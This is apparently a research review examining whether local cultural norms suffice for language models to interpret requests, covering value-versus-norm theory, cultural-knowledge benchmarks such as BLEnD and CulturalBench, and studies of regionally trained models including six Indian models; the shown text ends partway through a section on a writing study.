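# Are local cultural norms enough to understand a request? Evidence from localized and culturally steered language models

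## What would it mean for local norms to be enough to understand a request?

A large language model learns to continue text from an enormous body of human writing, and it picks up a good deal about how people live. Much of that writing is in English and reflects Western life, and the model's answers lean the same way. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that models fall back on Western norms when they judge dilemmas, interpret idioms or give advice. Some developers have responded by building models for a single country or region. Researchers have also tried to steer general models towards the norms of a particular place through retraining, prompting or other methods.

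People leave most of what they mean unsaid when they make a request, and a listener fills in some of it from local custom. Local norms would be enough to understand the request if custom were all the listener lacked. Localising a model would then be a fairly modest job of collecting customs and passing them on. The job is much bigger if requests also depend on a community's values, or on human values at large.

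### What goes into one answer

Suppose someone types, "What should I bring to dinner at my colleague's house?" They haven't mentioned a country or a budget, but a neighbour could answer in seconds.

Part of a good answer is following convention, an arbitrary shared standard that carries no judgement of right and wrong. If the asker decides to bake, the recipe should use grams and Celsius in Lyon, and cups and Fahrenheit in Ohio.

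A norm is a shared expectation in a community about how to act in a kind of situation. Norms cover whether a dinner guest should bring anything, whether wine is welcome, and whether the guest should refuse a second helping once before accepting it. They can be as arbitrary as conventions, but unlike in the oven example, people mind when someone breaks them. Russians take even numbers of flowers to funerals, for example, so a guest who brings a dozen roses to dinner has made a mistake.

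A value is a general priority, such as modesty or respect for elders, that can justify many norms and that people weigh against other priorities. Modesty might explain both why a lavish present would embarrass the host and why a good cook talks down her own cooking. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, draw on the social sciences to make the same distinction, that values are abstract and hold across situations, while norms apply to a particular context and role.

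That leaves the asker's own wishes, which local customs don't specify. Perhaps she has twenty euros to spend, would rather not buy alcohol, and hopes her colleague will come to see her as a friend.

Research papers often blur these distinctions. Dönmez and Falenska reviewed 281 papers on making language models behave in socially desirable ways. Their annotators labeled a paper's target "underspecified" more often than anything else, and found that "values" meant different things in different papers. A "culturally aligned" model may be one that can name a country's breakfast dishes, or one whose opinions on divorce match that country's average.

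### Giving a model a culture, and checking the result

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as forum posts from one country. This makes a lasting change to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the model can become outdated as norms change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that training on human preferences captures them as they were when the data was collected. In cultural prompting, the researcher names a country or culture in the prompt, often with an instruction to answer as a person from there. This leaves the weights unchanged.

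Researchers often test whether either method has changed a model's outlook by comparing its answers to a value survey with national results. The best-known survey is the World Values Survey, which has run since 1981 and covers about a hundred countries. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used a handful of its questions to place each country on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and is based on questions about the importance of God, respect for authority, national pride and abortion. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and is based on questions about trust in strangers, tolerance of homosexuality, happiness and willingness to sign a petition. Researchers can put the same questions to a model, plot its answers on the map, and use the distance to a country such as Indonesia or Sweden as a score.

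None of those questions concerns dinner guests. The map measures values and almost no norms, so it helps distinguish the two but is poorly suited to judging whether a model gives good advice. Plum and colleagues object to survey-based tests on similar grounds, arguing that they are static and measure what a model holds about cultures more than its ability to reason within one.

### The case for norms

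The sufficiency claim is that local norms supply the background needed to interpret a person's request, so nobody has to supply wider values as well. The closest idea in the literature is the theory of appropriateness, developed mainly at Google DeepMind and presented by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. According to this theory, people work out what kind of situation they are in and what kind of person they are, then do what such a person does in such a situation. They do most of this quickly and without deliberation, and they seldom calculate what would be best.

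The theory defines norms through sanctions, meaning expressions of approval or disapproval. It uses "convention" more broadly than the oven example does, for any pattern that people reproduce because of precedent. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) gives a later, more formal definition. When someone chooses between two actions, a and a′, in a context c, picking a is normative if at least one convention that holds among strangers in that society attaches approval to picking a or disapproval to picking a′. The definition does not include values or goals.

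Leibo and colleagues leave values out because, they argue, societies hold together despite deep disagreements about values. Their members share norms and institutions that prevent or resolve conflict. Leibo and colleagues also follow the political philosopher Michael Walzer in doubting that each culture builds its morality on a common human core. Whatever all cultures could agree on would be too general to tell a guest how to behave at a colleague's house. The argument has some merit, since a devout Catholic and an atheist in the same Polish town would be far apart on the Inglehart–Welzel map but would probably give the same advice about flowers for a host.

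Their best example comes from the philosopher Peter Railton. Martha's connecting flight is cancelled and she is stuck overnight in Dallas, where a college friend lives. She calls the friend without hesitating, accepts a bed, and insists on paying for dinner. The next morning she helps herself to food from the fridge but doesn't read the friend's diaries. Had she been stuck in Tokyo, where she also has an old friend, Kisho, she would have hesitated, unsure whether an unexpected call would be polite or whether an invitation to dinner would be an affront to his hospitality. Her values and her wish to see a friend are the same in both cities, but she doesn't know the norms in Tokyo. If she did, she could call him. However, Martha also worries that custom might oblige Kisho to entertain her when he would rather not, and learning the custom would only confirm that worry.

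Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) make a related argument from law and economics in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They compare instructions to an AI system with contracts, which never cover every contingency. If an agreement to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday has no clause for a hurricane that destroys the crop, courts and custom supply the missing terms. Likewise, a worker paid for each box she carries across a room will walk around a vase that nobody mentioned, because she can predict how others would react if she broke it. But a robot rewarded only for carrying boxes will knock the vase over if it is in the way.

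So far this supports the view that norms complete a request. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expressly reject building one community's particular norms and values into a machine, which they consider as hopeless as writing a complete contract. The vase hardly matters if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, but it matters again if it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. They want machines that can read the norms of any community, which requires much more than a list of customs.

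Current models seem weak at inferring unstated norms. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija, Hadfield and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer model in a group of models debating difficult exam questions. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages obeyed a hidden, pointless rule, such as writing the invented word "brimble" for "because". The team tried 48 such rules. Given only a record of earlier debates, the newcomer mostly failed to pick up the rule, even with help from a frontier model, and its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30 percent. Extra components for inferring rules helped unevenly, and the models that followed the rule best also copied more of the others' meaningless quirks. Noticing a norm is evidently much harder for these systems than following a stated one. The claim that local norms are enough is about what happens once the model knows the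 norm.

### The case for values

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) argues the other side with a thought experiment. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you own a device that brings about any outcome you can specify. You specify that she get as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. You add a condition against explosions, and she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

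Yudkowsky argues that adding more conditions to the wish will not help. A human rescuer avoids such plans because she foresees that the mother would die and does not want that, not because she has a stored rule against blowing up buildings with relatives inside. She also wants the mother unburned and not terrified, and would prefer the family dog to survive, though not at the mother's expense. Nobody can tell in advance which of these priorities a plan will affect, so whoever carries out the wish needs all of them. Yudkowsky therefore concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

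The dinner request also has unstated requirements, though the stakes are lower. The gift should not be stolen, and it should not make the host's children ill. No guide to Japanese or Brazilian etiquette mentions this, because such guides describe how places differ and leave out the norms that readers already share. A reader who lacked those shared norms would find the guide nearly useless.

Leibo and colleagues reply with the example of a cleaning robot from an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, which had to throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray mobile phones. Researchers at the time expected such common sense to be very hard to specify. A language model already has it, and one can simply tell the model to behave as a human janitor would. Yudkowsky answered readings of this kind in a note he added to his essay in May 2024. He said that his point was the complexity of what a powerful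 system would have to *want*, and that he had never meant that machines would fail to *understand* human values.

Both positions can be correct, because understanding the request is separate from caring about the mother. The sufficiency claim concerns understanding. The reply from Leibo and colleagues succeeds on that point, but it relies on the model already containing the large body of human background that Yudkowsky described.

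Other authors want both norms and values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should answer to standards appropriate to their social role, such as the role of an assistant, rather than to the preferences of whoever is using them. In their view, a good assistant also understands and respects the values of the person it helps, and these can take priority over her immediate request. They also warn that many social norms are oppressive. A guest who is expected to go to the kitchen because she is a woman may not want an assistant that always defers to custom.

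In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that values have another advantage: they come with reasons, which carry over to situations nobody foresaw. In one of their examples, a user asks about health and turns out to mean "vitality and joy", where an assistant might have assumed the longest possible life. Local norms could help with the tone of that conversation, but they would not show which of the two the user meant.

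### A weak and a strong reading

The claim that local norms are enough to understand a request has two readings. The weak one is that norms are enough when added to a general model that already has a lot of background knowledge about people, and the strong one is that they are enough without that knowledge.

The formal model that Leibo and colleagues published in 2026 makes the difference easy to see. They treat a person's next action, a, as a draw from a probability distribution

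p(a | φ(z)).

Here z is what the person currently has in mind, including what she sees and any relevant memories, and φ turns this into a prompt. The network p completes patterns, much like a language model trained on human culture. Suppose Alice is hungry and sees an apple and a banana. If z also includes the memory that eating apples is forbidden, she becomes less likely to take the apple. If the banana is replaced with a plate, Alice will not eat the plate, and she needs no memory that plates are inedible, because that knowledge is in p.

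A norm that a researcher writes into a prompt enters through z. On the weak reading, having the right norm in z is enough to understand a request if p comes from human culture. On the strong reading, it is enough even if p has no such history. Leibo and colleagues say that they start from actors who are already culturally competent, so their theory can support at most the weak reading.

The same applies to experiments on pretrained models. Every such model got its p from human writing, and removing that background would also remove the model's ability to read. A model with no human text behind it could not parse the sentence "guests here refuse an offer once before accepting it", let alone tell a polite refusal from a real one. The invented rules of Wynn and colleagues remove prior exposure to the norm itself but leave the rest of that background in place. Experiments can therefore provide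 only indirect evidence on the strong reading, for instance by comparing how much the same norm helps models with more and less background.

Pretraining also affects what a null result means. Suppose a model has the norm about refusing offers, and telling it that people in that place prize modesty changes nothing. Modesty may be irrelevant to the request, or the model may have already known the value or inferred it from the norm. Both explanations fit the weak reading, on which nobody needs to *supply* the value. Only the first would lend any support to the strong reading.

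### Four predictions

If the weak reading is right, four things should hold.

1. **Adding the norm improves the response.** The proper comparison is the same base model, the general model before anyone localised it, on the same request without the norm. A flat result is ambiguous, because the model may have been using the norm already. The opposite failure is possible too: Plum and colleagues describe models that register a cultural difference and then do not act on it in their advice.

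2. **Adding the value on top adds little.** Testing this takes an experiment that varies norm and value separately. An instruction to answer as a Korean would brings in both at once, along with whatever stereotypes the model holds.

3. **The gain needs no shift on value surveys.** A model could become a better adviser on dinners in Jakarta while its answers about God and petitions stay where they were. If responses improved only in models whose survey answers had also moved, that would count against the claim, though it would not prove that the values did the work, since one body of training text can change both.

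4. **The norm also settles new and conflicting cases.** This is the most demanding of the four, and the one that the sacred vase and the argument from reasons put under most pressure. Say custom calls for wine and the colleague has recently stopped drinking. A model that has the custom and suggests good chocolate instead has drawn on background it already held, which the weak reading allows. If it recommends the wine until someone explains what the custom is for, the norm was not enough. And where the right answer turns on what the asker herself wants, neither the norm nor the value behind it will produce that answer, and the model would do better to ask her.

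## What do benchmarks of everyday cultural knowledge measure?

Researchers usually measure how much a model knows about a place with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Benchmarks of cultural knowledge cover how people in a place live, and locals supply the answers. It helps to measure this knowledge before testing whether a norm improves the model's answer.

### How BLEnD turns daily life into questions

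BLEnD is one of the best-known benchmarks of everyday cultural knowledge. Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) built it because sources like Wikipedia seldom record details of ordinary life, such as what people eat on their birthdays or keep in their back gardens. Native speakers from 16 countries and regions wrote questions about food, sports, family, education, work, and holidays and leisure. The team removed duplicates and questions that made sense in only one country, which left 500 templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" They then inserted each country's name into every template and translated the results into the local languages.

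Five people from each place then answered every question. All had lived there for more than half their lives, with some exceptions for North Korea. They could give up to three short answers to a question, or say that they didn't know or that it didn't apply to their culture. Local reviewers removed answers from people who had misread the question, grouped variants such as "sleep" and "go to bed", and counted the votes for each group of answers.

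These questions come in two formats. In the short-answer format, the model writes its own answer, which is marked correct if any of the five locals gave the same one. In the multiple-choice format, the correct option is the most popular local answer, and the wrong options are answers from other countries. For example, a question about snacks in Greece might offer one snack from Greece and others from South Korea, Mexico and Algeria.

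The models that Myung and colleagues tested averaged 79 percent on short-answer questions about the United States in English, and 12 percent on those about Ethiopia in Amharic. GPT-4, the best of them, often answered food questions about West Java with seblak, a famous dish from the region, and it invented a basketball star for Azerbaijan. Most of its wrong answers about North Korea would have been right for South Korea.

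Many of these questions concern habits more than norms. For example, people rarely disapprove of a child for eating an unusual snack. BLEnD also covers when people eat dinner, which is useful for a guest to know, but she can't infer from it whether arriving twenty minutes late is rude.

### The 2026 extension

Much of the same team later turned BLEnD into a competition at SemEval, a yearly workshop where research groups attempt a common task. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark to 33 pairs of a language and a place, including Basque in the Basque Country and Tamil in Sri Lanka. More than 140 participants registered, and the organisers received 62 final submissions. The rules forbade training on the questions.

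For comparison, the organisers gave the questions to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, with simple instructions. It averaged 59.5 percent on the new short-answer questions. The top-ranked team got the same average, even though it used the newer GPT-5.2 and gave it documents about each region to consult. On the new multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 averaged 92.7 percent and the top team 94.8. Scores are higher on multiple choice partly because BLEnD's multiple-choice format leaves out questions on which all five locals gave different answers.

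GPT-4.1's short-answer scores ran from 31.2 percent for Morocco in Arabic to 85.2 percent for Singapore in English. For many places the organisers asked the same questions in the local language and in English:

| Place and local language | Score in the local language (%) | Score in English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| France (French) | 78.6 | 67.4 |
| Japan (Japanese) | 66.4 | 54.0 |
| Egypt (Arabic) | 64.6 | 58.2 |
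| Basque Country (Basque) | 46.0 | 53.6 |
| Ireland (Irish) | 41.0 | 60.0 |
| Sri Lanka (Tamil) | 38.6 | 47.4 |
| Morocco (Arabic) | 31.2 | 43.4 |

A low score in a less common language partly reflects trouble with the language, or with matching the model's wording to the answer key. Ignorance of Irish life can't explain the 19-point drop from English to Irish, since the questions cover the same customs in both languages.

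Scores also depend on how answers are matched. Ousidhoum and colleagues accepted only exact matches, after removing accents and grammatical endings where necessary, arguing that an answer with a similar meaning can still be wrong, as having a croissant for breakfast is different from having cake. But when one team had people regrade its answers about Iran, the score rose by 18 percentage points. A sixth local would probably fall well short of 100 percent too, because she would give some answers that none of the other five had thought of. *MSQA* (2026), a newer benchmark with 1,064 open questions, instead uses a language model to judge whether the response contains the right fact. It also has separate categories for social norms and for beliefs and values, which BLEnD does not.

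The scores on the older questions, which have been public since 2024, look very different. One team's system scored 97.8 percent on short answers about Ethiopia in Amharic, where GPT-4.1 scored 35.4, and 100 percent on China in Chinese. The organisers warn that developers may have tuned Gemini and GPT-5 on the published questions, so they base their main results on the new ones. The multiple-choice results also fit this suspicion, though less clearly. The best system on the old questions scored 98.5 percent, almost 11 points above GPT-4.1, while the best system on the new ones led it by only two points. The old and new questions cover different places, so tuning may not fully explain the differences.

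### CulturalBench

In *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) looked for questions that models get wrong. Volunteers described a custom from their own lives, such as Singaporeans leaving a packet of tissues on a seat to reserve it. An AI helper turned the description into a multiple-choice question, and the volunteer revised it until a model was more likely to get it wrong. Five people from the place then answered each question, choosing every option they thought correct. The team kept a question only if at least four agreed on an answer, which left 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions.

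In the easy version of the test, the model picks one of four options. In the hard version, it judges each option true or false separately and has to get all four right. OpenAI's o1, the best model at the time, scored 89.6 percent on the easy version and about 61.5 percent on the hard one, against 92.4 percent for people. Some of that drop comes from stricter marking. If its errors were independent, a model that judged each option correctly 89 percent of the time would get all four right about 63 percent of the time.

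The models did particularly badly when a question had more than one right answer. Chinese people use spoons as well as chopsticks, for instance, but models tended to choose only one. Their average on the hard version fell from 49.6 percent on questions with one right answer to 20.9 percent on questions with several. People's average fell by about six points.

On CulturalBench, GPT-4o ranked first in most regions, ahead of Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models had no clear advantage on the regions they came from. On East Asia, the Chinese models Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek V3 scored 58.8 and 61.3 percent, against 64.6 for GPT-4o, and the French model Mistral Large trailed GPT-4o by almost 12 points on Western Europe. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the ranking is out of date. Earlier results on BLEnD by Myung and colleagues came closer to showing a home advantage. Alibaba's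 Qwen 1.5 did best on China, and the Korean model HyperCLOVA X beat GPT-4 on North Korea. Language may explain some of the difference, since CulturalBench is entirely in English and these BLEnD results are for local languages.

### How well do models know what people approve of?

A norm differs from a habit in that people approve or disapprove of the behaviour. BLEnD and CulturalBench do not measure how strongly people approve or disapprove, but a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies does. Participants rated how appropriate they found 150 everyday scenarios on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. Each scenario placed one of 15 behaviours, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, in one of ten situations.

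In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating for every scenario in every society. All four models underestimated how much societies differ. For a given scenario, the standard deviation of their estimates across societies was, on average, 43 to 49 percent of the standard deviation in the survey. They also estimated behaviour to be less acceptable than people rated it, by 0.2 to 0.6 points on average.

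The models were also poor at telling which societies were stricter and which more relaxed. Within each scenario, the correlation across societies between a model's estimates and the survey averages was low. The averages ranged from 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 means a perfect match with the pattern and 0 means no relationship. Correlations were much higher for kissing and flirting than for talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about what they find vulgar. Asking in local languages generally helped a little, but no model reproduced the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic.

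The same models did far better at ranking scenarios by acceptability within one society. Earlier work by the same group found that language models estimate American everyday norms more accurately than most Americans do. The models therefore seem good at judging what generally suits a funeral or a party, but weak at judging how that changes from Algiers to Riyadh. This makes the weak reading of the sufficiency claim more plausible, since the models already have the background it relies on.

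When the team left out the name of the society, the models' estimates came very close to their estimates for the United States, but not especially close to what Americans in the survey said. A model with this default would tend to give Martha, the stranded traveller, much the same advice in Tokyo as in Dallas.

The survey is an imperfect standard for judging the models because its samples were not representative. About 70 percent of the respondents in an average society were students. But asking GPT-5 about students specifically barely improved its accuracy, and the samples agreed fairly well with representative surveys on three questions about values. The harder problem is that Eriksson and colleagues cannot say whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts failed to bring it out. Most of the models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and more of it might have helped.

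### Newer models

Recent models know more, but they are still weaker on everyday life. *PUMA* (2026) uses pictures and documents to test knowledge of Poland. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 85 on Polish geography and environment, 76 on history and culture, and 62 on contemporary life, up from Claude Opus 4.7's 36 on contemporary life. These scores aren't comparable with BLEnD's, because the model also has to interpret an image.

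Smaller open models show a similar pattern. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) tested 30 of them on quiz questions. They did well on history and geography but worse on music, films and celebrities. All 30 gave the correct diameter of the golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental town in India, but only four correctly identified what is on the pin that Katniss wears in *The Hunger Games*.

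Scores also fall when a question requires reasoning about a norm. On *CultureForest* (2026), which tests this kind of reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 92 on the easy questions, 53 on the medium ones and 51 on the hard ones. Models with similar scores on easy questions can differ widely on harder ones. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B both scored about 95 on the easy set, but on the hard set GPT-4.1 scored 52 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 34.

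### Whose answer counts as right?

For customs, a benchmark's answer key is a majority vote. On the average BLEnD question, the most popular answer got 3.16 votes out of five, so almost two in five locals didn't mention it. CulturalBench requires more agreement, keeping a question only if four people chose the same answer. This rule removed over 1,300 of the more than 3,000 questions that reached local reviewers. It makes the key more reliable, but it also removes customs on which locals differ.

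Competitors adapt to this. One of the best multiple-choice systems in the SemEval task was instructed to prefer widespread behaviour and, where regions differ, the nationally prominent norm. This makes sense for winning the competition, but less sense for advising someone whose colleague comes from a region or family that does things differently.

*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (Branco, Silva and colleagues, 2026) argues that BLEnD's style of question invites stereotypes. For example, a question about what young Spaniards usually drink in nightclubs requires a generalisation, and people who know Spain well may generalise differently. The paper also objects to reusing one country's questions for another, which in BLEnD led to a question about the main Thanksgiving dish in China.

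Using countries to stand for cultures also causes problems. Ousidhoum and colleagues acknowledge that defining culture by national borders is narrower than the definitions anthropologists use, and say they did so for practical reasons, though they collected separate answers in Singapore's four main languages. Chiu and colleagues encountered the problem in Britain, where people in England may not be able to answer a question about a Welsh custom. They sent such questions to a second group of reviewers, in this case people living in Wales, but the recruitment platform didn't allow this for most countries.

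### Hints in the options and in the question

A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly with less knowledge than the question seems to require. Chiu and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple program that never saw the question. It picked the option whose text was most closely related to the name of the country, so it could choose "chopsticks" for China, for example. The program scored 40.4 percent on the easy version, where random guessing would score 25 percent. A language model can use the same association, so some of its correct answers may reflect little more than a link between a country and a word.

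Naming the country in a question can also give the model too much help. People talking to a chatbot don't usually add "in Portugal" to every request, and Branco and colleagues call the country's name a "linguistic crutch". They wrote 327 factual questions in European Portuguese without naming the country, such as what year the republican revolution took place. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 35.8 percent correctly, and 77.7 percent when they told it to assume the context of Portuguese culture. With the same instruction, its score on 232 questions in the style of BLEnD stayed at about 55 percent, presumably because those questions already pointed to Portugal.

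Gemini therefore had the information to answer most of the questions it got wrong at first. It had not assumed they were about Portugal, which is a reasonable mistake when people in several countries speak Portuguese. The size of the effect depends partly on the choice of questions, since the team wanted ones whose answers differ between Portuguese-speaking countries and which, ideally, leading chatbots get wrong. The questions are also mostly about public facts, so the experiment provides more evidence about identifying the relevant country than about norms.

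It does, however, show that a model can know about a country without assuming by default that a question is about that country. Without the instruction, Gervásio 70B, a version of Llama 70B fine-tuned for Portuguese, scored 39.8 percent and Llama scored 25.7. With the instruction, Llama scored slightly higher, at 63.3 percent to Gervásio's 60.9. On these questions, fine-tuning seems to have made the model more likely to assume Portugal without adding much to what it could recall about the country.

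### Knowing the answer and using it

The sufficiency claim holds that knowing local cultural norms is enough to understand a request. A high score on short-answer questions is good evidence that a model has this knowledge. Adding a norm to the prompt could help more for places such as Morocco, where short-answer scores are low.

High multiple-choice scores are weaker evidence. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compares multiple-choice and written answers about the culture of the Igbo people of Nigeria. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B scored 89.9 percent on multiple choice, but when people graded its written answers to 59 of the questions, they found only two (3.4 percent) fully correct. GPT-4o mini scored 93.2 percent on multiple choice, yet its written explanations relied on Western assumptions. "Fully correct" is a demanding standard, and a partly correct answer can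 still be useful. But most models did no better when the researchers asked in English, so the Igbo language alone doesn't explain the poor answers.

Even real knowledge of a custom may not help a model answer a request that doesn't mention the custom. A benchmark question names the place and asks about the custom directly, but someone who asks for help planning a dinner may do neither. The model then has to recognize that a custom is relevant before it can apply it. The title of *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) describes how this can fail.

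MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from an AI university in Abu Dhabi, describes an experiment in which six open models recommended recipes to a simulated user. The researchers based the user on the breakfast habits of ten real people and ran 1,200 conversations. Google's Gemma models, which do well on older tests of facts, gave less suitable recipes than Meta's Llama models, which also asked better questions about the user. Volunteers who reviewed a sample of the conversations still found the recipes repetitive and full of clichés. A smaller model, Aya 8B, improved only when the researchers prompted it to ask about the user's background.

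## Do models built for one region follow its norms better than global models?

The most direct way to give a language model local knowledge is to train it, or train an existing model further, for the languages and users of one country or region. Such regional models include Bielik for Poland, Jais for Arabic speakers, and at least half a dozen for India. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) lists several more, including LLM-jp and Swallow for Japanese, EXAONE and A.X for Korean, and SEA-LION for Southeast Asia.

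### How developers make a regional model

Some developers train a regional model from scratch on a mix of text they choose. *Jais 2* (2026) describes a family of Arabic models trained this way, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters.

Most developers of regional models take an existing general model and train it further to predict the next word, now largely in the target language. In *Bielik 11B v3*, Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2026) describe doing this for Polish. They started with the French model Mistral 7B, enlarged it to 11 billion parameters by duplicating some of its layers, and trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). More than half of the documents were Polish, including court rulings, parliamentary debates and web forums. *Jais 3* (2026), released in November, comes in six sizes from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, each made from a general model called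 K2 Horizon.

Models often lose earlier abilities during continued pretraining, so the Jais 3 developers mixed in some of K2 Horizon's own training data. Natural text in the target language is also often scarce. Natural Arabic from the web and literature made up about 19 percent of the Jais 3 mixture, while translated and synthetic Arabic made up about 38 percent. Translated conversations can teach a model Arabic, but the people in them still follow the social norms of the English originals.

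The cheapest method is instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests paired with good answers. Developers often use it after continued pretraining, as with Bielik, but for some regional models they use little else.

Developers usually promise more than fluency. The stated goal of Jais 3 is to add "Arabic language, dialectal, and cultural competence" without losing the base model's other skills. Ociepa and colleagues aimed mainly at good Polish, but also wanted their example requests to be culturally relevant. Thomson (2026) instead presents a method for "sovereign AI" that changes a model's stance on contested geopolitical topics. It raised two models' scores on a 100-point test of ideological lean by roughly 75 points, while their general ability stayed within a point of its original level. Changing a model's stance on a border dispute, however, may not help it follow everyday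 local norms such as table manners.

### Six Indian models on values

In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether regional training aligns models with Indian culture. They compared six Indian models (Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2, Nanda, Aryabhatta, Airavata and Gajendra) with six global ones (GPT-4o, Mistral 3.1, Llama 3.1, Llama 2, Gemma and Aya). The Indian models had 7 to 24 billion parameters, and most of the global models were similar in size. Two of the tests concerned values and two concerned everyday practices.

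In the first value test, researchers asked each model ten questions from the World Values Survey, 100 times per question, and placed the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map. No model landed in the same quarter of the map as India. When the questions were in English and didn't mention India, every Indian model was further from India on the map than the United States is.

The second test used 94 questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys on which Indians and Americans differ. Agarwal and colleagues measured the similarity, Sim, between two sets of answers as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They then calculated which country a model was closer to, as a share of the distance between the two countries:

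nCAD = [Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)] / [1 − Sim(India, US)].

The result, the normalized cultural alignment differential, runs from −1 for a model that answers exactly as Americans do to +1 for one that answers exactly as Indians do.

One of the questions is whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. The answers were as follows:

| Answer | Indians (%) | Americans (%) | Sarvam-M (%) |
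|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 30 | 4 | under 1 |
| Somewhat good | 23 | 13 | under 1 |
| Somewhat bad | 11 | 19 | 1 |
| Very bad | 17 | 63 | 98 |
| Refused | 19 | under 1 | under 1 |

With base-2 logarithms, these rounded figures give Sarvam-M a similarity of about 0.23 to Indians and 0.59 to Americans. The similarity between Indians and Americans is about 0.48. The score is therefore (0.23 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.48), or about −0.7, a strong tilt towards the United States.

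Sarvam-M's average score over all the questions was −0.22, a stronger American tilt than that of Mistral 3.1, the model it was made from. No model leaned significantly towards India.

This score can get worse even as a model moves closer to both countries. Sarvam-M was closer than Mistral to both Indian opinion (average similarity of 0.44 versus 0.33) and American opinion (0.55 versus 0.43). In all four cases where Agarwal and colleagues tested both a regional model and its base, the regional model was closer to Indian opinion in absolute terms. That may not mean much, because a model that spreads its answers over several options will resemble any divided population better than one that gives nearly all its answers to a single option.

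### Six Indian models on customs and etiquette

Tests about cultural practices come closer to measuring norms. One used the 46 questions about India in CulturalBench, such as which god Hindus worship in the form of a monkey. All 12 models did better on the benchmark's questions about the United States than on those about India.

The other used 29 Indian stories from NormAd, a benchmark about etiquette. In one story, Sarah eats with her left hand at a friend's home, and the model has to decide whether this is acceptable, unacceptable or neither. The researchers gave three levels of help: the country alone, the country plus a value such as respect for hygiene in dining, or only the rule that people avoid eating with the left hand.

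The most useful comparison is between each regional model and its base model. The table gives scores on the Indian questions, with the base model's score first:

| Base model → regional model | CulturalBench (%) | Etiquette, country named (%) | Etiquette, rule stated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 81 → 79 | 61 → 35 | 78 → 64 |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 50 → 53 | 48 → 38 | 64 → 42 |
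| Llama 2 → Airavata | 57 → 52 | 36 → 36 | 39 → 41 |
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 57 → 45 | 36 → 37 | 39 → 39 |

Sarvam-M's two-point drop on CulturalBench amounts to about one question out of 46, so it is best read as no change. Its 26-point drop on etiquette amounts to seven or eight of the 29 stories. In one story, Emily passes the salt with only her left hand at a gathering in India. Mistral correctly judged this unacceptable, but Sarvam-M consistently accepted it.

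Random guessing would score 33 percent on the etiquette stories. Llama 2 scored barely above that before retraining, so its two Indian descendants had little knowledge of etiquette to lose. The evidence that regional training damaged this knowledge comes from the other two pairs.

The comparison may also be flawed because Agarwal and colleagues used versions of the base models that had been trained to follow instructions, whereas some of the Indian models started from versions that had not. A regional model might then score lower because it is worse at following the test's instructions. That can't easily explain Sarvam-M's result, since its score on American etiquette rose slightly, from 56 to 60 percent, under the same instructions.

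### Prompting the Indian models

Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the models had Indian knowledge that plain English questions didn't bring out. They tried telling each model it was an average person in India, and they tried asking in Hindi.

Neither the persona nor the Hindi questions helped much. The persona moved global models about 20 percent closer to India on the values map but moved Indian models only 6 percent closer. Hindi questions moved the Indian models 18 percent closer to India, but also moved them closer to the United States. On the Pew questions, the average shift in nCAD was between 0.02 and 0.06, depending on the method.

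Asking in Hindi lowered scores on CulturalBench's questions about Indian customs. Sarvam-M's score fell from 79 to 55 percent, even though Hindi is one of the languages its developers trained it for, and GPT-4o's fell from 85 to 64 percent. Using Hindi evidently did not give either model access to more local knowledge.

### Writing with an Indian model

Multiple-choice tests are weak evidence of what happens when people use a model, so Agarwal and colleagues also ran a writing study with 115 Indians. Each participant wrote about a favourite festival, food and public figure, and wrote an email asking a boss for time off.

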